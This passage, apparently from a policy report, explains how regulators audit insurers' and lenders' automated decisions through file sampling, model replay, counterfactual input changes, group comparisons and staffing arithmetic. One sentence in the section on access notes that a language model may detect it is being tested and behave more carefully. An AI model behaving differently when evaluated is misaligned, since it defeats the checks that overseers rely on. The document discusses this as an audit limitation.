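Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that replace ordinary Medicare for their members. The government pays them a fixed amount per person, so they can make more money by refusing care. They must cover whatever ordinary Medicare covers, so the inspector general could judge their denials by that standard.

The reviewers asked 15 of the largest insurers for every denial issued in the first week of June 2019, and drew 500 at random from about 283,000. The sample was split evenly between refusals to approve treatment in advance and refusals to pay for care patients had already received. The reviewers discarded 70 cases that were not real denials, such as duplicate claims. They estimated that about 40 percent of the payment denials on the insurers' lists did not belong there.

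Medical billing specialists checked the remaining 430 files against the rules and asked the insurers for missing records. They passed 162 files to a doctor. If the doctor thought the treatment was necessary, or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three doctors discussed the case and had to reach consensus.

| | Treatment refused in advance | Payment refused |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible denials that week | 12,273 | 160,378 |
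| Files reviewed | 247 | 183 |
| Denied although the request met the rules | 13% | 18% |
| 95% confidence interval | 9% to 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Estimated number that week | 1,631 | 28,949 |

Most of the wrongly refused payments in the sample resulted from employees' mistakes or badly programmed systems. Wrongful refusals of treatment more often happened because insurers applied criteria that Medicare doesn't have or asked for documents they didn't need.

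Within three months, appeals had led insurers to reverse about a fifth of the wrong refusals of treatment and a third of the wrong refusals of payment.

The review was careful, but it took three doctors to find against an insurer on medical grounds and only one to clear it, which probably made the estimate of wrong denials too low. The review also wasn't blind, because the billing specialists examined each insurer's justification and every file was a denial. The reviewers could read only the records that insurers gave them, so they might have missed a page that a scanner had dropped.

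The HHS Office of Inspector General returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which covers requests in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. The 19 insurers in the study refused 12 percent of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals and won 95 percent of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 17 percent of all refusals.

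A contractor called naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns, handled half the requests. It refused 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent when insurers decided themselves, and 97 percent of appeals against its refusals succeeded. PureSource News reports that naviHealth uses AI to assess patients' needs. But the 2026 study analysed data without a review of the files, so it can't establish whether software caused the higher refusal rate.

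The success rate on appeal is also not the same as the error rate. An insurer that rejects an appeal has to send the case to an independent reviewer, and losing there would hurt the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* suggests that insurers may prefer to give in. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because insurers gave in much less often over other kinds of care, reversing only 36 percent of appealed refusals for long-term hospitals and 43 percent for rehabilitation facilities, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*.

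Someone has to read the files to find out which explanation is right. The inspector general plans to read them, according to a passage that Awesome Capital (2026) reproduces.

### State Farm's wildfire claims

California's examination of State Farm is a good model of how to write up a file review, although the published findings don't mention AI. It also wasn't a surprise examination, since the insurance commissioner announced it on 12 June 2025 and asked wildfire survivors to send in complaints (California Department of Insurance, *Commissioner Lara Launches Investigation into State Farm Wildfire Claims*, 2025).

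Examiners alleged 398 violations in 114 of the 220 files they read, according to the California Department of Insurance's *California takes legal action against State Farm* (2026). For each type of violation, the examiners give the number of cases, State Farm's reply and, where the two still disagree, the department's answer. State Farm admitted, for example, that it sent 35 progress letters late and never sent another 44. It rejected all 21 findings that it had wrongly reduced payments for the age of parts of a house. The department replied that those parts included foundations and steel reinforcement, which normally last for decades.

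Examiners compared denial letters with the policy and found at least 12 cases in which State Farm had refused to pay for smoke contamination tests by citing a clause called "Right to Inspect". That clause lets the company inspect a house to decide whether to insure it, and has nothing to do with paying for tests. State Farm agreed that it had cited the wrong clause and promised not to do so again.

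State Farm said most of the problems were administrative, according to California Insider's *California Insurance Regulators Say State Farm Mishandled Wildfire Claims*. It blamed many of them, like its late replies to claimants, on claim handlers' mistakes in particular files, and held team meetings to remind staff of the rules.

The defence that an error was specific to one file is plausible when a tired employee forgets a letter, but much weaker when a scanner drops every second page, because the scanner's fault recurs in other files under the same conditions.

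### Finding everyone with the same problem

The main advantage of examining software over human casework is that a software fault often leaves a pattern examiners can search for. When a clerk misreads a record, examiners can reread that clerk's other files, but they can't predict which ones contain another mistake.

The inspector general's review describes an insurer whose system should have sent claims from providers with several tax numbers to an employee, who would pick the right one. Because of a programming error, the system picked a number itself, treated a physiotherapist as outside the insurer's network and refused to pay $108. The insurer found the error when the reviewers asked for the file. It then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims.

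In the imagined case, examiners would search the table of decisions for denials where fewer pages reached the model than arrived by fax. Suppose they find 3,000. Some of those claims might have failed even with the second page, so the examiners read 60 of them, chosen at random, and conclude that the insurer should have paid 54. About 2,700 of the 3,000 denials are probably wrong. The examiners should also read some denials the search did not pick out, in case the fault takes another form, such as a page that arrived but was too faint to read.

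What to search for depends on the cause:

| Cause of the error | What to search for | How the search can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lost input | Denials with fewer pages than the fax log shows | The log may be incomplete |
| Rule that the policy doesn't contain | Denials that give the same reason | Some letters may give a vaguer reason |
| Faulty model version | All denials by that version | Many of them may be correct |

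A learned model may also make a mistake that fits none of these rows, because its score depends on a combination of inputs that nobody can state as a rule. Examiners can look for claims that resemble the one it got wrong, but they can't be sure they'll find them all. If the clue is in the files' text rather than the table, they could have a language model read every file and flag similar cases for a person to check.

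The search also works for human decisions when employees share a template. A search of State Farm's letters for "Right to Inspect" should find most of the denials that cite the wrong clause. If all 12 known cases were among the 70 smoke and ash files that examiners read, about 500 of the 2,900 claims in that group would have the same problem. The department's published findings don't mention such a search.

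In June 2025 the Texas Department of Insurance found mistakes in tables that GEICO, a large car insurer, used to set prices by type of car. The mistakes affected over 13,000 policyholders, according to the department's *Official Order of the Texas Commissioner of Insurance* (2026). GEICO put that at less than 1.1 percent of its active policyholders. Even at 1.1 percent, a random sample of 109 files would have had about a 30 percent chance of containing no affected policyholder. Department staff instead found the mistakes in the company's rate filings. The order doesn't mention AI, but a wrong entry in a table spreads the same way as a fault in a model.

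A regulator can also act on one file without looking for others with the same problem. A new GEICO customer in Philadelphia lost her insurance after a tool that uses AI selected her for extra checks. She believed she had sent the right documents, and drove uninsured without knowing it. After she complained, Pennsylvania's attorney general reached an agreement with GEICO that gives customers an extra week and requires fewer documents, according to Insurance Journal's *After Complaint, GEICO to Modify Cancellation Process That Uses AI* (2026). GEICO admitted no violation. The reported terms help future customers, but a search of past cancellations might have found others who had lost their insurance the same way.

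### From the criticism to the final report

For claim 2026-104417, the examiners would write in their criticism that the doctor sent two pages and the model received one. They would attach the list of 3,000 similar denials so that the insurer couldn't dismiss the error as Employee 31's oversight. The insurer might still fairly object that the fax log counts cover sheets as pages, and the examiners would then have to remove from the list any claims where only a cover sheet was missing.

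If the examiners finish on 30 June 2027, NAIC's timetable gives these latest dates:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Department delivers the draft report | 60 days | 29 August |
| Insurer comments | 30 days | 28 September |
| Department resolves disagreements and completes the report | 30 days | 28 October |
| Insurer accepts the report or requests a hearing | 30 days | 27 November |

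By then the denial is 20 months old. If nobody repaired the scanner during those 150 days, the insurer would deny about 1,200 more claims with missing pages.

A company can act sooner because it receives the criticisms during the examination. GEICO began sending refunds during a New Jersey examination as the department identified errors, according to Insurance Journal's *GEICO Returns $10.5 Million to New Jersey Policyholders* (2026). The department found that GEICO had, among other things, charged unapproved rates and cancelled policies for improper reasons, in a pattern that affected more than 15,000 customers. When a fault is still harming people, examiners should send the criticism the same day and ask when the company will fix it.

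Real examinations and reviews often take longer than NAIC's timetable suggests, since the period under review ends well before the examiners finish:

| Review | Latest decisions reviewed | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage file review | June 2019 | April 2022 | 34 months |
| Nursing facility refusals | June 2024 | June 2026 | 24 months |
| GEICO in New Jersey | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 months |
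| State Farm wildfire claims | July 2025 | May 2026 | 10 months |

Companies can then reply that the findings are out of date. A group representing Medicare Advantage plans said this about the inspector general's 2026 study of long-term hospitals and rehabilitation facilities, which used data from 2024 (MedCity News, 2026). With software the argument will often be partly right, because the insurer may have replaced the model two or three times before the report appears. But the insurer still owes money to people whom the old version wrongly refused. The new version may also have the same fault, and replacing the model would not fix a fault in the scanner.

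### Repaying the people affected

Texas ordered GEICO to find every policy priced with a wrong entry, recalculate the premium and refund any overcharge with 5 percent simple interest. Texas gave GEICO until 30 November 2026 to pay and until 15 January 2027 to send the department a spreadsheet listing each customer's overcharge, interest and payment date. The department can check the spreadsheet against the full list of policies, which is much better than accepting the company's written assurance that it has repaid everyone.

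Denied health claims are harder to put right. If the patient has already had the treatment, the insurer can pay the bill with interest. But a patient who was refused approval in advance may have paid for the treatment personally, chosen a cheaper one or gone without. The records may not show which, so the insurer has to contact all these patients and offer to reconsider, although it will be too late for some of them.

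Fines vary widely. Texas fined GEICO $30,000, or about $2.30 for each affected policyholder, while New Jersey added a penalty of $1.2 million, or about $80 each, for a wider range of violations. California can seek up to $5,000 per violation from State Farm, or $10,000 if the violation was wilful. It has alleged 432 violations, including 34 that came from complaints, so the maximum is about $2.2 million, or $4.3 million if all of them were wilful.

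A penalty per violation would give an insurer a strong reason to resist tracing an error to other cases. At $5,000 per violation, finding that one wrong denial was among 2,700 could raise the fine from $5,000 to $13.5 million. Departments could reduce the fine for a company that finds the other cases itself and repays the policyholders affected. GEICO reported a different pricing error to Texas in January 2025, five months after discovering it. It expected to repay more than $18 million on over 80,000 policies, according to the Texas Department of Insurance. A heavy fine for every policy might have discouraged that report, though a company that risks nothing by waiting has little reason to look for errors.

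### Returning to check the repair

A department can suspend part of a fine until it has checked that the company kept its promises. Massachusetts fined GEICO $275,000 over its accident reporting and suspended another $275,000 until a future re-examination, according to Insurance Journal (2014). In Washington State, GEICO agreed to two years of monitoring, including several audits, after a database error overcharged 25,267 customers. The state suspended a $50,000 fine on condition that GEICO complied, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

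A suspended fine gives the company a reason to make the repair, but also a reason to hide a failed one. It therefore seems more useful to make the return visit unannounced than the first, if advance notice would give the company enough time to hide the problem.

The department can check many software repairs with full notice and without a visit. To check the scanner, for example, it can request three months of new decisions and compare the page counts with the fax log. If the insurer has installed a new model, examiners should also draw a new sample from that model's decisions.

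A follow-up examination, like a first one, is worth making unannounced when the system doesn't record what employees do, or when examiners have already found altered files. Suppose the insurer promises that employees will read the whole medical record before they agree to a denial, but its software doesn't log which pages they open. Training records would show only that employees attended a meeting, so examiners would have to arrive unannounced and watch a few of them at work. A surprise visit also makes sense if complaints about the same fault continue after the company has reported it fixed.

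The department should avoid returning at a predictable time, since nursing homes and truckers both seem to relax after an inspection. It could tell the insurer that examiners will return once between three and eighteen months after the final report, and draw the date at random. Three months is long enough for patients to start appealing the new system's decisions. The visit can be short because the examiners already know which fault to look for.

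## Re-running the system and comparing groups of people

To find faults that don't show up in individual files, examiners have to run the model again or compare how it treated thousands of people. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant whose score is just below the cutoff. The income on file is correct, the letter gives the true reason, and an examiner who reads the file finds nothing wrong. If the model lowers the scores of graduates of certain colleges, each of their files will look just as sound.

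### Replaying past decisions

In a replay, examiners run recorded inputs through the model version that made the original decision and check whether it produces the same output. For the imagined insurer, they might pick 1,000 of the year's 500,000 claims at random and load the version and settings the insurer recorded for each. A conventional model does the same arithmetic every time, so all 1,000 scores should match, except perhaps in the last decimal place.

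If 40 don't match, their pattern can suggest why:

| What examiners see | Likely cause | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| All the mismatches date from the same two weeks | The insurer used a version it hasn't disclosed | The vendor's record of updates |
| The mismatches are in files that staff edited later | The inputs changed after the decision | The files' edit history |
| The scores match but the recommendations don't | The insurer used a different threshold | The log of settings |
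| The output changes each time examiners repeat the run | The model is partly random | Further runs of the same claims |

Some of these causes involve no wrongdoing. For example, if an employee corrects a patient's date of birth in May, re-running a decision from March will use the corrected date unless the system keeps the old one.

Replaying a few hundred claims can be enough to expose an undisclosed version of the system. If that version made 1 in 100 decisions and its scores differed from the disclosed version's, a random sample of 299 claims would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that it decided.

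A perfect match means that the records are probably genuine and that the insurer has handed over the right model, but the decisions may still be wrong. For example, claim 2026-104417, the one with the lost page, would score 0.74 again because the recorded input contains only the first page.

Language models are harder to replay. They usually generate each word partly at random, so the same claim can be denied in one run and approved in the next. Engineers can turn off most of this randomness, but rounding differences that depend on what else the server is processing can still change an answer. The developer may also have retired the model version that made the original decision, or the system may have looked up a guideline that has since changed.

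Examiners can allow for randomness by replaying every claim twice. If the model denies a particular claim with probability *p*, the chance that two runs disagree is

2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If the system hasn't changed, a replay should disagree with the original decisions about as often as it disagrees with another replay. If two replays of 1,000 claims disagree on 30 of them, each should also disagree with the original decisions on about 30. If a replay and the original decisions disagree on 80, something besides randomness has changed. Examiners have to draw these claims from everything the model scored. A sample of denials would contain too many claims that the model usually pays and happened to deny once, and these would produce mismatches even if nothing had changed.

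Repeated runs can also reveal a fault that no file would show. If the model denies the same claim in 60 runs out of 100, the patient's coverage depended on chance, even if the insurer could defend either decision. An insurer that knew this should probably have sent the claim to an employee without the model's recommendation.

### Changing one fact

Examiners can also change one fact in a real case and see whether the decision changes. If they add the missing page to claim 2026-104417 and the model then recommends payment, the page's absence caused the denial.

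Re-running the system is a good way to check the reasons given in refusal letters. If a letter gives low income as the reason, examiners can raise the income to a level typical of approved applicants. If the model still rejects the application, income was probably not the main reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises consumer lenders, found in examinations that some car lenders had never checked whether their method for choosing these reasons was accurate (CFPB, *Supervisory Highlights*, 2025).

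To test for discrimination, examiners change a fact that should make no difference, such as the applicant's sex or first name. They should do this for many applications, because the fact may matter only in combination with others. If they switch 1,000 applicants from female to male and 12 refusals become approvals, with no changes the other way, the model is treating women worse. With a language model, they would have to run both versions of each application several times and compare the approval rates.

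Some changes make an applicant's file describe a person who couldn't exist. If an examiner lowers the applicant's age to 25 but leaves 30 years of employment in the file, the resulting score will mean very little.

A bigger limitation is that a model can disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input. Most lending models have no race field for examiners to change, but they may use postcode or college, which are correlated with race. Changing the postcode would show its effect on the score, but not how much that effect disadvantages Black applicants as a group or whether postcode predicts repayment.

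### Comparing groups over all decisions

In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 10,000 applications. Blind reviewers work out which applicants met its written standards. (In practice they would read a sample from each group and estimate the totals.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Approved | 4,800 (60%) | 900 (45%) |
| Qualified | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified but refused | 400 (8% of the qualified) | 160 (16% of the qualified) |
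| Unqualified but approved | 200 (7% of the unqualified) | 60 (6% of the unqualified) |

The approval-rate ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, below the 0.8 rule of thumb. But a lender that made no mistakes would have approved 62.5 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.8. Most of the gap therefore exists because a smaller share of group B qualified.

The error rates are more worrying, because a qualified applicant from group B was twice as likely to be turned away as one from group A. If the lender had refused only 8 percent of qualified applicants in group B, 80 more of them would have got a loan. Examiners need to compare both approval rates and error rates, because a lender could reach equal approval rates by refusing qualified people in group B and approving unqualified ones in their place.

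An ordinary file sample is too small for comparing groups. Among 100 random applications, about 20 would come from group B, and the margin of error on the difference in approval rates would be about 24 percentage points. With all 10,000 applications, it would be about 2.4 points.

Reviewers also cannot easily tell who was qualified, because a lender has repayment records only for the people it lent to. They can apply the lender's written standards instead, but if those standards are unfair, the error rates will look fine and only the approval rates will hint at the problem.

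### Estimating race and ethnicity

US rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants about their race except for home loans, and many other firms don't record it. In those cases, examiners have to estimate race from names and addresses.

Suppose 30 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70 percent are white, leaving out other groups for simplicity. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. The probability that the applicant is Black is then

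(0.3 × 4) ÷ (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 63%

The address raises the estimate from 30 to 63 percent. A newer version of the method also uses first names. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in the neighbourhood, which isn't quite true.

Wrong guesses tend to hide a gap. Suppose that of the people examiners label as group B in the earlier example, only 70 percent belong there, and that 95 percent of the group A labels are right. If the mistakes have nothing to do with who gets approved, the measured approval rates are

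group B: 0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 60% = 49.5%

group A: 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 45% ≈ 59.3%

The ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, and the lender now seems to meet the 0.8 rule.

Mistakes in labelling applicants by race can also exaggerate a gap in approval rates. The method identifies Black applicants most reliably in neighbourhoods where nearly everyone is Black. If applicants there have lower incomes than Black applicants elsewhere, the people it labels as Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole. Examiners can check for this by testing the method on home loans, where many applicants state their race.

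Estimates like these can support a finding about 2,000 people, but they are a poor basis for deciding which of them to compensate. It would be fairer to compensate everyone the faulty rule affected, for example every applicant who lost points because of their college, whatever their race.

### Searching for an equally accurate model

Once examiners find a gap, they have to ask whether the lender could have avoided it. Many inputs contain overlapping information about who will repay, so two models can be almost equally accurate and still refuse different people. Examiners or the lender can therefore train a large number of alternative models and look for one with a smaller gap. The results might look like this, where accuracy is how often the model gives a worse score to a borrower who defaulted than to one who repaid:

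| Model | Accuracy | Approval-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's current model | 80.0% | 0.75 |
| The same model without the college input | 79.9% | 0.80 |
| Trained to keep the gap small | 79.6% | 0.86 |
| Trained to keep the gap very small | 76.0% | 0.95 |

The lender would find it hard to defend its current model against the second one. Whether 79.6 percent is close enough to 80 is a matter of judgment and depends on how much the extra defaults would cost. If examiners try hundreds of models, the best one will look better than it is, partly through luck, so they should retest it on loans they didn't use in the search.

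At credit card lenders, CFPB examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse results than white applicants in both approvals and pricing, and that some scoring models contributed to this. The examiners then used free, publicly available software to build alternative models with the same type of algorithm and the same credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that seemed able to reduce the gap meaningfully while predicting about as well.

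The examiners told the lenders to run their own searches, document the business need each model serves, and explain why they chose that model. The lenders had begun to do so by January 2025.

Examiners found car lenders using models with more than 1,000 inputs. The lenders kept any input that appeared to improve accuracy, without working out by how much, even when their own analysis showed that the input strongly predicted race or another protected characteristic.

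These findings are the best evidence that examiners can do this work and that fairer models are often available. They provide little evidence of how much fairer those models are, because the CFPB published no figures and did not name the lenders or say how many there were.

### The dispute over unequal outcomes

The Bureau has since abandoned the policy. In spring 2026 it told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Disparate impact is the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others. The Bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

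In April the Bureau also changed the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. It now reads the Act as not covering disparate impact. The change took effect on 21 July, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

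The legal case for the change rests on the Act's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under housing and age discrimination laws. According to Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the Bureau argues that the Act lacks the kind of language about effects found in other statutes, and that the old rule relied only on legislative history.

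Comparing groups could also push lenders into direct discrimination. Groups differ in income and savings for reasons a lender didn't cause, and in the worked example even a lender that made no mistakes would only just meet the 0.8 rule. A lender worried about its statistics might quietly favour applicants by race to improve them.

NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* cites about 50 years of consistent practice by Congress, courts and regulators in support of the old rule. Supporters' best argument about AI is that intent is the wrong thing to look for, because a model with 1,000 inputs can disadvantage Black applicants without anyone wanting it to, and there will be no written evidence of intent. Requiring proof of intent also gives lenders a reason not to test their models, since a lender that never measures a gap can't be accused of having wanted it.

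Unequal outcomes alone weren't enough to show a violation under the old approach either. A lender could defend a model by showing that it served a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory model would meet. This standard seems right. A gap in outcomes is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak proof of wrongdoing. A lender has little excuse, however, for keeping a model after learning that a fairer one predicts just as well.

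It is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading in its rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Home lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some state laws still allow such claims over other loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Texas's 2025 AI law, by contrast, prohibits intentional discrimination, and Orrick notes that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to prove it.

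### Colorado's missing test

The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* would have required life insurers that use outside data about customers, such as credit scores or shopping habits, to compare approval rates across racial and ethnic groups. Each insurer would have estimated its applicants' race and ethnicity from their names and addresses, then compared the rates after allowing for age, gender, tobacco use, and the type and size of policy.

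An insurer would have passed if the differences in approval rates between white applicants and other groups were statistically insignificant or below five percentage points. This test can give the opposite result from the 0.8 rule. Statistically significant differences between approval rates of 95 and 90 percent would have triggered more testing, although their ratio of 0.95 passes the 0.8 rule, while rates of 12 and 8 percent would have passed with a ratio of only 0.67.

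An insurer with a larger gap would have had to find the inputs responsible by fitting one statistical model without race and another with it. Under the draft, any outside input whose weight differed between the two models would have counted as unfairly discriminatory. Taken literally, this test is too strict, because almost every weight will shift slightly in real data. It is also too lenient towards traditional inputs such as income, which the insurer could have kept even if they caused most of the gap.

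Colorado has never adopted a testing rule, but it has a governance rule, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025). Since October 2025 the rule has covered car and health insurers as well as life insurers. They must keep an inventory of their models and versions, explain significant changes and monitor for any decline in performance. Every year they send the state a report of at most ten pages, in which an officer attests that the company complies. The inventory of versions would help examiners prepare a replay. But the regulation applies only to models that use outside data, which for health insurers excludes medical records, so it would not cover a claims model that uses only those records.

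The report is supposed to describe the insurer's tests for racial discrimination, but Colorado has waived this part because it hasn't specified the tests. As of October 2025, the waiver was due to end with that year's reports, according to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025). In June 2026 the state extended the waiver until it adopts a testing rule, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. For now, an officer can attest to full compliance even if nobody has compared racial groups.

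Colorado has also weakened its AI rules outside insurance. In May 2026 it replaced its general AI law before the law took effect, and dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Connecticut's rules for insurers may become stricter than Colorado's. Rodriguez reports that the state has proposed requiring insurers to carry out ongoing testing and to be able to halt unauthorised actions by AI.

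### A settlement with a student lender

In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over its lending models. The state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* details the allegations, which Earnest denies.

Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An examiner reading a single file would probably have missed such a disparity, because a lender can plausibly argue that graduates of colleges with high default rates are riskier borrowers.

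Earnest also designed a later model, at least in part, to reproduce past refinancing decisions that the state considers arbitrary and unfair. Such a model would do well in any test that used those decisions as the right answers.

Refusal letters were another problem. Employees chose the reason from a menu that sometimes left out inputs the models used, such as the college's rank. If the true reason was missing, they picked a different one.

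The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for discrimination every year and to stop using the college's default rate. Earnest must also keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how the company used that prediction and the outcome, and provide raw data when the state asks. It must keep records of its decisions for four years. With an archived copy of the model, those records would be enough to re-run the decisions.

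The state acted almost eight years after Earnest dropped the college input from its refinancing model, so a test of the live model in 2025 would not have found that input. There seem to have been no comparable state settlements over AI lending in 2026.

### What access each test needs

A regulator can do a useful amount of this work without ever getting hold of the model:

| Test | Least access that will do | What more access adds |
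|---|---|---|
| Group comparison | Recorded decisions, with names and addresses if race is missing | Full files, to judge who was qualified |
| Changed inputs | An interface for submitting cases and seeing the results | The model itself, to find which inputs matter without guessing |
| Replay | Recorded inputs and an interface to the archived version | A copy of the model, to be sure which version is running |
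| Search for a fairer model | The training data and enough detail to train alternatives | Repayment records from after the training period, to test the winner |

When examiners test a system through an interface, the firm can see what they submit and could connect them to a more generous version than the one its customers get. Examiners can guard against this by mixing some old claims into their test cases. If the interface doesn't return the scores recorded for those claims, either the records or the interface must be wrong.

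Full access raises the most objections, because the training data may contain private medical or financial records and the model may be a vendor's trade secret. Examiners can avoid taking copies by working on the firm's own computers, as long as they choose what to run and can verify that it ran.

A test outside live operation covers only the part of the system that examiners run, even if they have full access. Until June 2023, a rule in the first of Earnest's three application stages automatically refused anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder, before they had submitted a full application. A replay of the final scoring model would have left out these people, as well as anyone deterred from applying. A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual.

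Employees can also create a gap. Until 2018, Earnest's staff could overrule the model on both approvals and prices, without a written policy on when to do so. Examiners can check for this by comparing groups on the model's recommendations and again on the final decisions. If the approval-rate ratio is 0.90 for the recommendations and 0.75 after employees have reviewed them, the employees' changes account for most of the gap.

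## Spreading examinations across too few examiners

An examiner who spends a month re-running one insurer's model can't spend that month reading another insurer's files. Suppose a department has four examiners to oversee 240 insurers that use AI to handle claims. If each examiner works 1,800 hours a year, the department has 7,200 hours in total. If a full examination takes 1,200 hours, the department can complete six a year, and each insurer can expect one every 40 years.

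The department could reach more insurers with shorter reviews. Dropping two of the six examinations would free 2,400 hours, enough for 40 reviews of 60 hours each. The department would then cover 44 insurers a year and reach all 240 in about five and a half years.

At half an hour a file, reviewing NAIC's first sample of 109 files takes about 55 of the 60 hours available, which leaves five for requesting the data, checking it and writing up the results. A reviewer might settle for 50 files, which would take 25 hours. To have a good chance of catching a fault that affects 0.5 percent of denials, examiners need 598 files, or about 299 hours, so only a full examination has enough time. These figures don't include the time doctors spend deciding claims again.

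### Deterrence when examinations are rare

An insurer that knows about a fault and would rather not fix it has to consider how likely examiners are to come, how likely they are to find the fault, and what it would then cost:

expected penalty = coverage × chance of detection × penalty

Coverage here is the share of insurers that the department examines in a year. Suppose an insurer saves $200,000 a year by ignoring the misread billing code for home oxygen, which causes 0.5 percent of its denials. A sample of 598 files has a 95 percent chance of including an affected one, and a sample of 50 has about a 22 percent chance. If the department picks insurers at random and examiners recognise the fault whenever they see it, its two plans compare as follows:

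| | Six full examinations | Four full examinations and 40 short reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers seen in a year | 2.5% | 18% |
| Chance of catching this insurer in a year | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Penalty needed to outweigh the saving | $8.4 million | $3.8 million |
| Penalty needed if short reviews can't detect the fault | $8.4 million | $12.6 million |

Twenty short reviews take as long as one full examination, so they deter more if each is at least a twentieth as likely to find the fault. They deter less when only a full examination could find it. For example, examiners may need to compare thousands of applicants to discover that a lender penalizes graduates of certain colleges.

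Even $3.8 million is close to the most that California can seek from State Farm if every alleged violation was wilful. Refunds make up some of the difference, because an insurer that must repay every wrong denial since the fault began, with interest, gains little from going undetected for a few years. But refunds work this way only if the records go back that far.

A regulator also needs the power to enforce its orders. More inspections would not have helped much at Rana Plaza, a factory building in Bangladesh that collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. *From chasing violations to managing risks* (Blanc, 2016) reports that inspectors had ordered the building closed before the collapse and the owners had ignored them.

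If 10 of the 40 short reviews reveal something that calls for a full examination, the follow-up would take 12,000 hours, more than the department has in a year. It should probably keep its four full examinations for the insurers with the worst results.

Arriving unannounced can also take up examiners' time. With 60 days' notice, the insurer prepares its data while the examiners work on another case. If all four arrive unannounced and the only engineer who can extract the claims is on holiday, they might lose a week each, or 160 hours in total. If that happened every time, an examination would take 1,360 hours and the department would complete about 5.3 a year. Each examination would then have to find 13 percent more violations to match the yearly total with notice, which is unlikely when examiners mainly read past decisions. A half-day unannounced visit by two examiners, with ordinary notice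 for the rest of the examination, would add eight hours plus travel.

### How many examiners the states have

Most states have fewer examiners than the hypothetical department. At the end of 2020, state insurance departments employed the equivalent of 207.5 full-time market conduct examiners, according to NAIC's *Insurance Department Resources Report* (2021). California, New York and Missouri had 40 percent of them. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia reported none, and the median state had one.

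Some departments with no examiners rely on other staff. Virginia, for instance, had 19 market conduct analysts. Still, the departments together employed about 600 people to investigate individual complaints and about 600 to examine insurers' finances, so examining how insurers treat customers was a small part of their work.

AgentSync, a company that sells insurance licensing software, quotes NAIC's figures for the following year. The departments completed 385 examinations of market conduct, 128 of both market conduct and finances, and 961 of finances alone. The first two groups total 513, or one for every 12 insurers in the country.

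But an insurer needs a licence in each state where it operates, and insurers held about 82,000 of these in 2020. By that count, a state would examine a given insurer's conduct once every 160 years. This exaggerates the problem, because many licences cover very little business, some examinations serve several states, and departments concentrate on the larger companies. Even so, NAIC's remark that departments generally examine companies every three to five years fits solvency examinations much better than examinations of how insurers treat customers.

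The same figures give a rough idea of how much work an examination takes. In 2020 the departments also had about 41 market conduct examiners on contract. If all the examiners worked 1,800 hours a year and only on examinations, each of the 513 examinations took about 870 hours. Market conduct staff made up 4.3 percent of the departments' employees. If they also accounted for 4.3 percent of the $1.6 billion that the departments budgeted for 2021, an examination cost about $140,000. This estimate is very loose because these employees also do other work and the insurers pay for many of the contractors.

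Coverage can improve quickly when a department hires. New Hampshire licensed nearly 1,300 insurers in 2020 and had six market conduct examiners. In the year to June 2024, it filled long-vacant posts and carried out more market conduct examinations than in any other year of the past decade, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2024).

At least 46 states now have someone in charge of AI, but these officials are short of staff themselves, so a department may struggle to borrow expertise from them. In a survey of 33 states and territories, 75 percent named understaffing as one of their biggest challenges and 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). Only 44 percent could set statewide AI policy on their own, and just over half could enforce it. These officials also have no particular power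 over an insurer or a lender, because their job is to oversee the government's own use of AI.

### Cuts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

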